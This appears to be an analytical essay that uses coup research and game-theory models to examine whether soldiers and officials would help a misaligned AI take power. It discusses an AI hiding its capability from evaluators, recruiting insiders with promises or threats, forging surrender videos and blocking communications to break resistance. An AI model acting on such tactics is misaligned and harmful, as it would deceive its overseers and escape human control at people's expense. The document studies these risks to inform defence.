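"Trust" here means the commander's estimate of the chance that the AI would keep its promise if it won. The brigade is worth most to the weakest AI, because it doubles that AI's chance of winning, but the commander won't join that AI even if he trusts it completely. He needs very little trust to join an AI with a strength of 90, but his brigade adds only one percentage point to its chance of winning.

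The AI and the commander could most easily agree somewhere between these extremes, when the brigade still makes a difference and the commander no longer thinks he is joining a lost cause. If he trusts the AI very little, he waits until his help barely improves its chances. An AI that placed an enormous value on victory might still reward him for raising its chance of winning by one percentage point, especially if it could easily provide the reward. So the mismatch in timing makes early bandwagoning unlikely and late help less valuable, but it doesn't rule out a deal.

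The example also considers one commander at a time. If all ten changed sides together, even the weakest AI would win at once.

An AI that expected to become much stronger might wait, because a brigade that adds nine percentage points today would be almost worthless to it later. Waiting is a bad plan if humans might shut it down or build a rival first. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume AIs that could take over very easily, in many ways. Such an AI would never need a brigade. An AI that could not win so easily might badly need human help, and it would have to weigh the risks of moving early against the risks of delay.

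Human challengers usually can't count on growing stronger with time. *A long walk to freedom* (Williamson, 2018), a study of 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006, found that nonviolent campaigns become less likely to succeed as they go on, partly because participants drift away and partly because the security forces become less likely to defect. Armed rebellions keep a fairly steady chance of success, and one in Chad fought for 24 years before it won. An AI's strength would come from computers and machines rather than crowds, so it need not fade in the same way. Officers who refused to join it at first might have better reasons to join later.

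That assumes officers could tell how strong the AI was. Mohseni also models an AI that humans would halt if they knew it was highly capable. Whether or not it is misaligned, such an AI does best by hiding its capability as long as the expected benefit of being left to continue exceeds what it loses by hiding. For example, if evaluators would catch it 30% of the time and continuing is worth 1 to it, the expected benefit is 0.7, so it hides if it would lose less than 0.7 by doing so.

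An AI that hides its strength gives people who would join the likely winner no reason to think it will win. It could reveal its strength privately to a few people, but each of them might report the AI. If it approached 20 officers and each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 88%.

Early help for an AI is therefore most likely to come from people who aren't bandwagoners, such as believers, people in desperate trouble, or people it has paid in advance. It could also come from followers of a human plotter like the one Forethought describes, who thinks the AI works for him. Soldiers could join him while the AI's own bid for power was still too weak to attract anyone, giving the AI their help when it was most useful.

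## Whether defectors could escape the fate of everyone else

An officer who joined an AI at just the right moment would still gain nothing if it went on to treat him like everybody else. Defecting for a reward makes sense only if the defector can end up better off than the people who stayed loyal. Whether he can depends on what the AI does with humans once it has won, and there are broadly three possibilities:

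- Everyone dies, including the people who helped.
- Everyone lives on similar terms, perhaps in comfort, but nobody has any power.
- The AI treats its allies better than everyone else, by sparing them or by making them richer or safer.

If an officer's choice doesn't affect who wins, he has a reason to defect for reward only if the AI favors its allies. In the other two cases, he would meet the same fate whichever side he took.

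Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, mention several ways an AI takeover could be a catastrophe. Humanity could lose control of its future, all humans could lose their rights and the chance of a good life, or humans could go extinct. These outcomes apply to humanity as a whole, with no exception for collaborators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that most goals a misaligned AI might have would be bad for people, because people need very specific conditions to flourish.

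### Would a victorious AI kill people?

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bleakest case. His *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. It could use the energy stored in plants and animals, and if it collected all the sun's light, Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who might build a second superintelligence. Being useful would protect people only until the AI could make something more useful from the same atoms. Similarly, the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and those that remain are here because some people like them.

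An AI like this would have no more use for its old allies than for anyone else. Soares does not rule out an AI that cares about humans a little, but he thinks building one is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive could therefore outweigh the gain from killing them. He puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. He worries most about war between powerful AIs, where a few days' delay could decide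 the winner and none of them could leave people alone without risking defeat.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take about the same fraction of an AI's resources as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. But he would presumably give up $77 to avoid killing someone, which is closer to the choice the AI would face. The comparison therefore leaves open whether an AI would care even that much about people.

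In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die in expectation, and there is about a 25% chance of extinction. He considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that ruins Earth for people | 15% | About 30% of people, in expectation |
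| An AI that actively wants people dead | 4% | 8% chance that it kills many |
| The struggle for power itself | 5% | About 25% of people, in expectation |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people, in expectation |

The figures for the struggle for power assume that industrial growth does not cause extinction. To estimate the risk that it does, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care a little itself, or expect others, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing people. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient or never gets around to acting on it. Together these give about a 30% risk of extinction, which he lowers to roughly 25% because some AIs might care a good deal about people or not want rapid growth.

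He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Estimates of AI doom are largely gut feeling, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also reports. Other people's guesses differ a lot. One commenter on Soares's post gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but later decided this was too high. A participant in another discussion put expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%, arguing that an AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. Armies, hospitals and power grids protect people fairly well until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly.

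Killing everyone would be hard. According to an analysis in Scientific American, some people would probably survive even a nuclear war that an AI started. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, though the analysis still describes pandemics as a plausible extinction threat.

Outcomes in which some people die and others live matter most to a potential defector, because an AI could favor its allies in them. By Greenblatt's figures, about half of expected deaths occur in outcomes short of extinction. If an AI protected its allies in all of those outcomes, an ally's chance of surviving a takeover would rise from about 50% to 75%. If the participant who expects either few deaths or nearly total death is right, such outcomes are much less likely, and the AI's protection would raise an ally's chance of survival by much less.

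Greenblatt's definition of takeover also makes his estimates hard to apply to an offer from an AI. He leaves out cases where AIs gain power by paying humans or trading with them and largely keep their side of the deals. An AI that rewarded the people who brought it to power might therefore not count as having taken over.

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to win otherwise. Weaker AIs would also have the greatest need for human allies. He mentions that an AI might kill fewer people to keep such allies for a time, but that would protect the allies only during the transition.

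### Why human rulers keep their allies alive

Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of humans, because they already build its server farms, mine its minerals and connect it to their weapons. That is a good reason to keep people as long as they do this work better or more cheaply than machines, but it would protect engineers who stayed loyal to the government just as much as those who defected.

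In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argues that Hitler murdered other groups but protected his inner circle, probably because he still needed people's cooperation, and that without this need he might have replaced almost everyone. Another replies that most human desires are about other people. On this view, even a tyrant wants someone to love him or cower before him, and he can't have that if nobody is left.

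A human ruler who no longer needed his allies' help might therefore still keep them for their company, but an AI might not want company.

### AI rule that people could live with

Some people think AI rule might be tolerable. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a small group of humans. Developers reward models for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Someone who seized the world would probably be worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seized it would have shown that its training failed to make it accept human control, but that training might still have given it fairly good values.

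Davidson has doubts of his own, because future models will probably spend much more of their training on tasks a computer grades, which could teach them drives such as finishing on schedule instead of concern for people. One LessWrong commenter objects that AI systems have often learned goals their trainers never intended. The commenter also argues that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out.

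Davidson's comparison could matter to an officer who serves an aspiring dictator, but it matters much less to one who serves a democracy, because that officer's alternative to the AI is not a dictator.

If an AI would treat everyone equally well, an officer who is convinced that life under it would be better has a reason to help it win only if he could decide the contest. If he couldn't, his life would be the same whether or not he helped, so he would have no reason to risk prison.

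### What defecting costs a pivotal officer

When the expected fate is death, the incentives run the other way, as an illustrative example shows. The numbers are invented. Suppose that survival is worth 100 to an officer and death is worth nothing. The AI has a 50% chance of winning. If humans win, he survives. If the AI wins, it kills everyone except some of its allies, each of whom has a 1% chance of survival. Defection is then worth

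0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5

But his defection also makes the AI more likely to win, and an AI victory would probably kill him. If he raises the AI's chance by 0.001, his expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Set against his benefit of 0.5, he still gains about 0.4 by defecting. A general whose defection raises the AI's chance by 0.1 has an expected loss of 10 for the same benefit, so he does much better to stay loyal.

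The dividing line depends mainly on how much safer an ally would be than everyone else. Defection pays, in the absence of any punishment, if it raises the AI's chance of winning by less than

q × (b − a) / (1 − b)

- q is the AI's chance of winning if the officer stays loyal.
- a is the chance that someone who did not help survives an AI victory.
- b is the chance that an ally survives it.

The table shows the limit when q is 0.5.

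| Survival of others (a) | Survival of allies (b) | Defection pays if it raises the AI's chance by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0% | 10% | 5.6 points |
| 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| 50% | 75% | 50 points |

The last row uses the most generous reading of Greenblatt's figures. A limit of 50 points means that even an officer who could guarantee the AI's victory would lose nothing by doing so. This limit assumes that life under the AI would be no worse than life under humans. If the officer values life under the AI half as much, the limit falls to 10 points. A pivotal officer therefore has a strong reason to stay loyal when helping the AI would do little to save him, and a much weaker reason when helping would probably protect him.

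### A danger that nobody can avert alone

Suppose that each of 100 officers can raise the AI's chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points by defecting, and that the AI's allies have only a 1% chance of surviving if it wins. Each officer gains at least 0.1 by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all 100 defect, the AI's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, and the value of each officer's prospects falls from 50 to about 11. This is a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

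Paine's finding that competent armies stay loyal against radical challengers may therefore not hold for an army of officers who decide separately.

Punishment can help keep officers loyal. If humans would impose a penalty of 5 on defectors after winning, the expected penalty for defecting is about 2.5. This outweighs the 0.4 that the unimportant officer would gain, so he stays loyal, as the general would even without the penalty. However, the penalty deters people less as the AI gets stronger, because humans have to win to impose it. Once the AI's chance of winning passes about 85%, the unimportant officer defects despite the penalty, while the general stays loyal.

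A junior engineer who guards the only shutdown switch might affect an AI's chances far more than any of ten interchangeable colonels, so senior rank does not always make someone pivotal. If the engineer's defection alone would raise the AI's chance of success by 0.4, he would lose about 40 by defecting. If the same control were divided among 100 people, each would contribute 0.004 and gain slightly by defecting. Fear of a shared fate therefore restrains a few gatekeepers better than a large number, though a small group is more vulnerable to a single believer or a successful blackmailer.

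People also rarely know how much their own choice matters. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that his switch is all that keeps the AI from certain victory, and that otherwise his choice changes nothing. On average, defecting still raises the AI's chance of winning by 0.01, twice the limit in the first row of the table, so he should stay loyal.

### Do people hold back from a danger they share?

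The Syrian army's collapse in December 2024 suggests that shared danger may not be enough to keep soldiers at their posts. Low pay and the loss of foreign help explain much of the collapse, but it may also have mattered that an Alawite conscript, however much he feared the rebels, could not have saved the regime by staying.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Others who take the danger seriously still work at AI companies. Some may think, like the unimportant officer, that leaving would change nothing, while others may believe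 that they make extinction less likely by staying. None of them has defected to an AI, so their conduct shows only that people can fear a shared catastrophe and still help to build the technology that might cause it.

Even pivotal people may take such a risk if the alternative looks just as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The general in the example stays loyal because a human victory is worth 100 to him. If he expected his own government to execute him, or a foreign enemy to conquer his country anyway, a human victory might be worth close to zero to him, and the AI's 1% would look attractive.

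### Family, strangers and the next ten years

An officer who cares mainly about his family may be easier to recruit. Suppose he values seven lives equally, including his own, and the AI would either spare all seven or kill all seven. For the unimportant officer, the gain from defecting rises to about 2.8. The penalty still falls only on him and is still about 2.5, so he now defects. But if the AI offered to save him and let his children die, the offer would do little to tempt him.

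Concern for strangers has the opposite effect, and in principle very little of it is needed. Raising the AI's chance of killing nearly everyone by 0.001 means about 8 million more expected deaths. If the officer valued each stranger's life at a billionth of his own, he would count those deaths as a loss of 0.8, twice what he gains by defecting. In practice, few people weigh a change in risk of a tenth of a percentage point this way.

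Defectors who expect to die sooner have less to fear from sharing everyone else's fate. Greenblatt counts an extinction as the result of a takeover if it happens within 300 years, so some of the people who helped the AI might die of old age first. Suppose an AI keeps its allies alive for ten years and then kills them. A 30-year-old captain who expected to live another 50 years loses 40 of them, while a 70-year-old general who expected to live another ten loses nothing, unless he cares what happens to others afterward. Senior officers tend to be older, so some of the people with the most power to help an AI may have the least personal reason to fear what it does later.

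### Acting on a belief about the AI

Officers have to choose before they know what the AI will do, so they act on what they believe about it. Mistaken beliefs matter most in people who could change the result. Suppose the general whose defection adds 0.1 to the AI's chance believes that it would spare 75% of its allies and nobody else. He thinks that defecting raises the value of his prospects from 50 to 85. If the AI would in fact kill everyone, defecting lowers that value from 50 to 40 and worsens everyone else's prospects too, so he would have had reason to stay loyal if he had known.

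Officers could easily make this mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Those who do may picture an AI victory as an ordinary change of government, in which the winners look after their friends. Officials who work every day with a polite and helpful AI might also expect it to stay that way as a ruler. An AI seeking allies would have strong reason to encourage both beliefs.

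Officers might also make the opposite mistake, wrongly expecting an AI to kill everyone and fighting to the death against one that would have left them in peace. A government can use that fear to keep its most important people loyal, whether or not the fear is justified.

An unimportant officer is harder to frighten into loyalty. Suppose he thinks there is a 98% chance that the AI would kill all its allies along with everyone else, and a 2% chance that it would spare half of them. By his estimate, an ally has a 1% chance of survival, as in the example, so he still gains by defecting if nobody will punish him. Telling him again that the AI will probably kill him does little good, because he already expects to die if it wins, whatever he does. To change his mind, the government would have to convince him that helping the AI gives him almost no chance of special treatment, or that he will be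 caught and punished if humans win.

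## Siding with the expected winner when no reward is offered

An officer who expects no reward from an AI's victory might still refuse to fight it because he expects his colleagues to refuse too and is afraid of resisting alone. A challenger can create that fear without promising anyone anything. Research on military coups suggests that this fear strongly influences officers.

### Why officers back the likely winner

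In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, because each officer wants to end up on the side that most of the others choose. Some scholars instead treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and others as a sort of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000.

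Seven of the coup attempts Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed there said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed whoever seemed likelier to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Beth Rabinowitz adds in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that commanders did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or start a firefight with fellow soldiers.

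Plotters can exploit this by making their success look inevitable. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh explains that they announce on television or radio that they have already won, usually before it is true. Unit commanders who believe the announcement then support the plotters, which makes it true. Singh calls this "making a fact" (Sutton 2016, reviewing *Seizing Power*).

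The weaker side can also make people expect it to win. During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey.

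Singh's statistics support the theory less firmly than the interviews do. He finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and that the outcomes of past coups help predict the next one. Both findings make sense if officers are guessing what other officers will do. But Sutton objects that a general may succeed more often because he commands more troops. The interviews have weaknesses too. They come mostly from one country, and officers who backed the winner may prefer to remember doing it for their soldiers' sake.

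Orbach also thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. On 20 July 1944, German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Once it was clear that Hitler had survived, this claim was no longer credible, because everyone assumed soldiers would not follow a revolt against him while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the city center, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to put down the revolt, and nobody with influence could support it any longer.

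In both cases, officers' shared beliefs determined which predictions they found plausible. Such beliefs could also help humans against an AI. If every officer knows that nearly all the others would hate to live under an AI, a claim that the army has gone over to it will sound absurd. A claim that the army has given up would sound less absurd, because people can give up without changing their minds about living under an AI.

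The officers' own reasons only partly apply when the challenger is an AI. A commander facing a hopeless fight would still want to spare his soldiers, if surrender would save them. He would have less reason to worry about killing fellow soldiers, unless the AI had human troops. In a coup, that worry holds back both sides, which is partly why so many coups end with little bloodshed.

### A model without the reward

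A simple model can separate the fear of resisting alone from the hope of reward. In it, an officer must choose between resisting an AI and standing aside, and his choice alone cannot affect who wins.

- b is what he gains by resisting if enough others resist too.
- c is what he loses by resisting if too few others do.
- a is what he gets by standing aside, whoever wins.
- p is his estimate of the chance that enough others will resist.

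Resisting is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c. He resists if this is at least a, which is the case when

p ≥ (a + c) / (b + c)

Suppose b is 10 and c is 8. If the AI gives people who stand aside a reward worth 2, an officer resists only if he thinks the chance that enough others will resist is at least 0.56. If the AI gives them nothing (a = 0), the threshold falls to 0.44. An officer who puts the chance at 0.5 would therefore stand aside for the reward but resist without it. An officer who puts it at 0.3 stands aside in either case.

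Removing the reward therefore weakens bandwagoning but does not end it. At a threshold of 0.44, officers still do whatever they are sure the others will do, so a shared expectation that everyone will fight, or that everyone will stand aside, makes itself true. An AI that looked unbeatable could still get all the officers to stand aside, but it would have to frighten them more. It would have to lower an officer's estimate from 0.6, for example, to below 0.44 to change his or her mind, rather than to below 0.56 as when a reward is offered.

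The zero in this example means that the AI leaves a bystander alone, while a resister who loses gets −8. If the AI would kill both, a is also −8 and the threshold is zero, so an officer loses nothing by resisting, however few people join him. Bandwagoning can therefore occur without a reward, as long as the AI treats resisters worse than bystanders.

Because each expectation can be self-fulfilling, the model so far doesn't predict which one officers will hold. Economists often settle this with a global game, a coordination game in which people receive slightly different private information about how strong a government or its challenger is. Suppose each officer makes his own estimate of the AI's strength. An officer who is barely willing to resist can't tell whether his colleagues are mostly more hopeful than he is or mostly less. As the differences between estimates become very small, he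 comes to regard every share of resisters as equally likely. If it takes 60% of officers to stop the AI, he therefore sees a 40% chance that enough will resist.

This gives a definite prediction. Resistance holds as long as the share of officers it needs is no more than 1 minus the threshold.

| What standing aside is worth (a) | Chance an officer needs before he resists | Largest share of officers that resistance can need and still hold |
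|---|---|---|
| 2 (a reward) | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0 (left alone) | 0.44 | 56% |
| −4 (half the resister's loss) | 0.22 | 78% |
| −8 (the same loss) | 0 | 100% |

If stopping the AI requires half of the officers to resist, resistance collapses when the AI offers a reward and holds when it doesn't. If stopping it requires 70%, resistance collapses either way. An AI that could be stopped only if nearly everyone opposed it could therefore win without offering a reward, as long as it would leave bystanders alone.

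### Two groups watching each other

*Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2018) uses a global game with two groups. Opponents of a regime decide whether to rebel, while its supporters decide whether to desert. Each person has to guess what the rest of their own group and the other group will do.

The regime survives if its basic strength plus its supporters' help exceeds the share of opponents who rebel. Suppose its basic strength is 0.2 and full support would add another 0.5. If 80% of supporters stay, the regime's total strength is 0.6, and 60% of opponents must rebel to bring it down. If only 20% stay, 30% of opponents are enough. Opponents are therefore more likely to rebel if they expect desertions, and supporters are more likely to desert if they expect a large revolt.

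Because of this feedback, punishing rebels more harshly also makes a ruler's supporters more loyal, since they expect fewer people to rebel. Rewarding supporters discourages rebels in the same way. News that everybody hears also has a bigger effect than it would if only one group had to coordinate.

The most important part of the model here is Tyson and Smith's finding that supporters and opponents adjust equally to public news, even if one group has much better private information. A minister who knows that the regime is sound still has to react to gloomy headlines, because they affect what people with worse information will do. A ruler therefore can't keep his officials loyal just by telling them privately that all is well.

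Tyson and Smith prove these results mathematically but do not test them on real revolts. The results would also need changing if the challenger is an AI. Human opponents hesitate because each is afraid of rebelling alone. An AI that relied on machines or copies of itself might not have this problem, and would not lose its nerve as the Soviet plotters did. Officers could still scare off its human followers by appearing united, but they might not scare the AI. The feedback between the two groups would be weaker, since only the government's side would have to guess what its own members would do.

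Their payoffs also help to correct an unrealistic feature of the small model, in which standing aside is worth the same whoever wins. A bystander usually does quite well if others defeat the AI for him. Let a_H be what he gets if the humans win and a_AI what he gets if the AI wins. The threshold becomes

(a_AI + c) / (b − a_H + a_AI + c)

If both values are zero, the threshold is 0.44, as before. If a bystander gets 7 after a human victory and someone who fought gets 10, the threshold rises to 0.73, so people who can enjoy a victory without fighting for it are harder to recruit.

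If the AI treats bystanders as badly as resisters, the threshold is still zero, because a resister does no worse if the AI wins and somewhat better if it loses. Tyson and Smith rule this case out by assuming that deserters do better than supporters when a regime falls, which is usually reasonable for human challengers. Even where that assumption fails, the officer can still have reason to fear resisting in vain if fighting itself harms him. Suppose fighting lowers his payoff by 1 whoever wins, perhaps because he has to leave his family. With a_H at 7 and a_AI at −8, he resists only if he sees at least a one-in-three chance of success.

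### Evidence from coups and defections

Economists have only recently begun to fit models like these to data on coups. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a global game to analyze coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. The data include 839 country-years with at least one coup attempt, and attempts succeeded in 376 of them. The model separates what participants would gain from a coup, how strong the regime is, and how well participants can judge its strength.

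Baker and colleagues then used the model to estimate how history might have differed under other conditions. If countries had been more democratic by one standard deviation, the model predicts about 7% fewer coups. Better information would have made almost no difference to the number of successful coups. It would mainly have spared people from joining large coups that failed, reducing those from three to about one. If this is right, better information does more to help people avoid joining the losing side than to change which side loses.

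These results come from a model that assumes coordination works as the theory describes, so they can't show that it does. Baker and colleagues also assume that whether a coup takes place depends only on what participants would gain. They classify coups by size and report that 71 of the 82 strong attempts succeeded, while none of the 198 weak ones did. This difference may not be evidence that coups need many participants, because the weak attempts may have failed by definition. Baker and colleagues count an attempt as weak if their source labels it a conspiracy, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists conspiracies separately from coups that succeeded.

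Baker and colleagues cite two laboratory studies of global games. One found only limited support for the predictions. In the other, people's behavior better fitted a simpler theory, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. A colonel may not reason his way to the thresholds in the table above, but he could still be afraid of resisting alone.

In the model, no coup takes place unless participants expect to benefit from it. Applied directly, it would predict that a challenger with nothing to offer never begins a bid for power. But an AI might not need human recruits to begin one. The defenders would then have to coordinate, and their motivating benefit would be keeping the government they had.

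*Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* (Del Río, 2022) studies politicians instead of soldiers. It follows the careers of 15,013 members of parliament and ministers in 12 undemocratic countries that held elections. More of them defected during economic downturns, when the ruling party was weak and had many factions, and when the government's control of the media declined. Del Río argues that potential defectors need to know how many other insiders and voters are also unhappy, and that independent media help them find out. The defectors mostly hoped to gain something, however, such as a better position in an opposition party. The findings support the idea that expectations matter, but they don't show how people behave when the challenger offers nothing.

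The success rates of coups may also be poor evidence about what makes regimes fall. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. If so, about half of all coups succeed because plotters wait for roughly even odds, whatever the regime is like.

### Threats without rewards

An AI that could not convince people that it would reward them might threaten them instead. It could warn an officer that it would punish him for resisting, but the warning would influence him only if he also believed the implicit promise that the AI would spare him if he stood aside.

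The threshold depends on s, the chance that standing aside would save the officer from the punishment that resisters get if the AI wins. If he gets nothing for standing aside when the humans win, and b is still 10, the threshold is s × c / (10 + s × c).

| Chance that standing aside brings safety (s) | Threshold if punishment costs 8 | Threshold if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.91 |
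| 50% | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mild threat has little effect on an officer who doubts that obedience would save him. A terrible threat can affect him even if he thinks obedience gives him only a 10% chance of safety, since he would give up a lot to keep that chance. No threat works if he is certain that everyone will meet the same end whether or not they obey.

Capozza reaches a related conclusion about human plotters. In that model, winners purge losers, so undecided officers hurry to join the side they expect to win. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a coup, but only up to a point, because "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". Capozza also concludes that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. One possible reason, based on the table, is that people gain nothing by obeying a ruler who might kill them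 anyway.

A misaligned AI would want officers to believe that it was certain to win and would be ruthless toward anyone who fought it, but harmless to everyone else. The more convinced they were of its ruthlessness, the harder it might be for them to believe it would be harmless to those who didn't fight.

Threats have some advantages over promises of reward. The AI would have to carry them out only against people who refused to cooperate, so threatening a million soldiers would take almost no resources if they all gave in, whereas paying them could be expensive. The AI could also prove that its threats were serious before it won, by publishing one official's secrets or attacking one base while the others watched. While it was still fighting, it would have a reason to carry out its threats, since each reprisal would help to frighten the next person.

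After a final victory, punishing former resisters would deter nobody, so the AI's threats to do so would have the same commitment problem as its promises of reward. Threats of harm during the fighting should be more believable.

An AI might also be unable to punish everyone who defied it. Suppose it can punish only 100 people, and each of them loses 8. If 100 people resist, each can expect to lose 8. If 1,000 resist, each has a one-in-ten chance of punishment and an expected loss of 0.8. Resisting is therefore safer when many others resist, which gives each officer another reason to wait until he is confident that they will.

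### If an AI controls what officials see

Human plotters have trouble controlling the news. In Turkey in 2016, they seized a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on another by phone, and angry crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach thinks plotters would find it nearly impossible to silence every channel in a modern country. An AI that had broken into phone networks, broadcasters and military communications might come much closer. It could block the president's call or broadcast a convincing imitation of him announcing his surrender.

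Such an AI could make resistance collapse even if most officers wanted to fight. It would only have to convince each of them that the others had stopped. If it could also hide resisters' messages, hundreds of officers might stay in their barracks, each believing he was alone.

A message may affect people less when they see it separately than when they all see it together. In the interview with On the Media, Singh says that Twitter is good at spreading information but does so privately. A national broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning that viewers know that others have seen it too, and know that the others know this. An AI could send each officer a different message designed to frighten him, but he would have to guess what his colleagues had received, and officers who share a building can compare their messages.

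An AI would also have trouble showing confidence the way a human leader does. Singh thinks the Turkish plotters were wrong to have a newscaster read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face risks his life if he fails, so viewers assume that he expects to win. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos helped defeat a coup by appearing on television in uniform to oppose it. An AI has no face to show, and viewers might suspect that any general who spoke for it was a fake. Cutting the power to a base might work better, because the soldiers there could see the effect for themselves.

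Distrust could also make the messages less effective. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem for human rulers. In a very repressive country, people cheer the ruler whether or not they like him, so neither he nor his opponents learn much from the cheering. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu seems to have overlooked this in late 1989, when he addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

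The same reasoning applies to fake evidence of surrender. Suppose an officer resists only if he thinks there is more than a 44% chance that enough others will resist. His estimate is 70% when he sees a video of several units giving up. He believes that such a video would certainly appear if resistance were collapsing, and that the AI might fake one if it were not. If he puts the chance of a fake in that case at 10%, the video lowers his estimate to 19%, and he stands aside. If he puts it at 90%, his estimate falls only to 68%, and he resists. He resists as long as he puts the chance of a fake above about a third.

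If an AI is well known for forging videos, its forgeries might achieve very little, but an officer who isn't fooled may still worry about colleagues who are. Suppose it takes half of the officers to stop the AI, and he expects 60% of them to believe a forged video and stand aside. The rest would be too few to stop it, so he should stand aside too, even though he knows the video is false. Tyson and Smith's well-informed minister, who reacts to headlines he doesn't believe, is in the same position. Private warnings from the government wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because each officer would also need to know that the others had heard the warning and taken it seriously.

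Distrust can also hurt the government. An officer who has learned to doubt everything on his screen will doubt a real message that other units are holding out. This does no harm if he already thought that enough people would resist, because he will fight anyway. But if he puts the chance at 40%, just below the threshold, he needs good news before he will fight, and he won't believe any message that brings it. A government near collapse may not even try to persuade him. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) models a state and an opposition leader who both know how strong the regime is and can each spend resources to distort what citizens learn about it. In the model, a regime on the brink of collapse does best to give up on propaganda, while the opposition goes on producing its own.

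## Refusing, fleeing and standing aside

An officer who believes that resistance is collapsing can, without contacting the AI, ignore an order, go home, or work so slowly that it makes no difference. These all count as defection, but they depend much less on the challenger than changing sides does.

### Leaving without joining

Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, distinguishes several acts that researchers tend to study separately. Deserters leave to avoid danger, and can do so alone. Mutineers defy their superiors as a group, usually over a grievance such as pay, and normally stay in the army. Dworschak uses the word "defection" only for soldiers who leave and openly support the opposition.

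People can refuse orders, flee or stand aside without bargaining with the challenger. Joining it usually requires a bargain, though a believer may not ask for one. A colonel who brings over his brigade wants to know what he will get and whether the challenger will keep its promise, while a private who slips out of the barracks at night is mostly worried that the military police will catch him.

Suppose the private's pay is worth 3 to him and he counts the danger of the next battle as a loss of 5, so staying is worth −2. Going home is worth 1, but there is a 20% chance that the police will catch him and impose a penalty of 10. Deserting is therefore worth −1, so he deserts. He would stay if his pay were worth 5, or if the police caught 40% of deserters. This calculation includes the danger the challenger creates in battle, but not what the challenger would do after winning.

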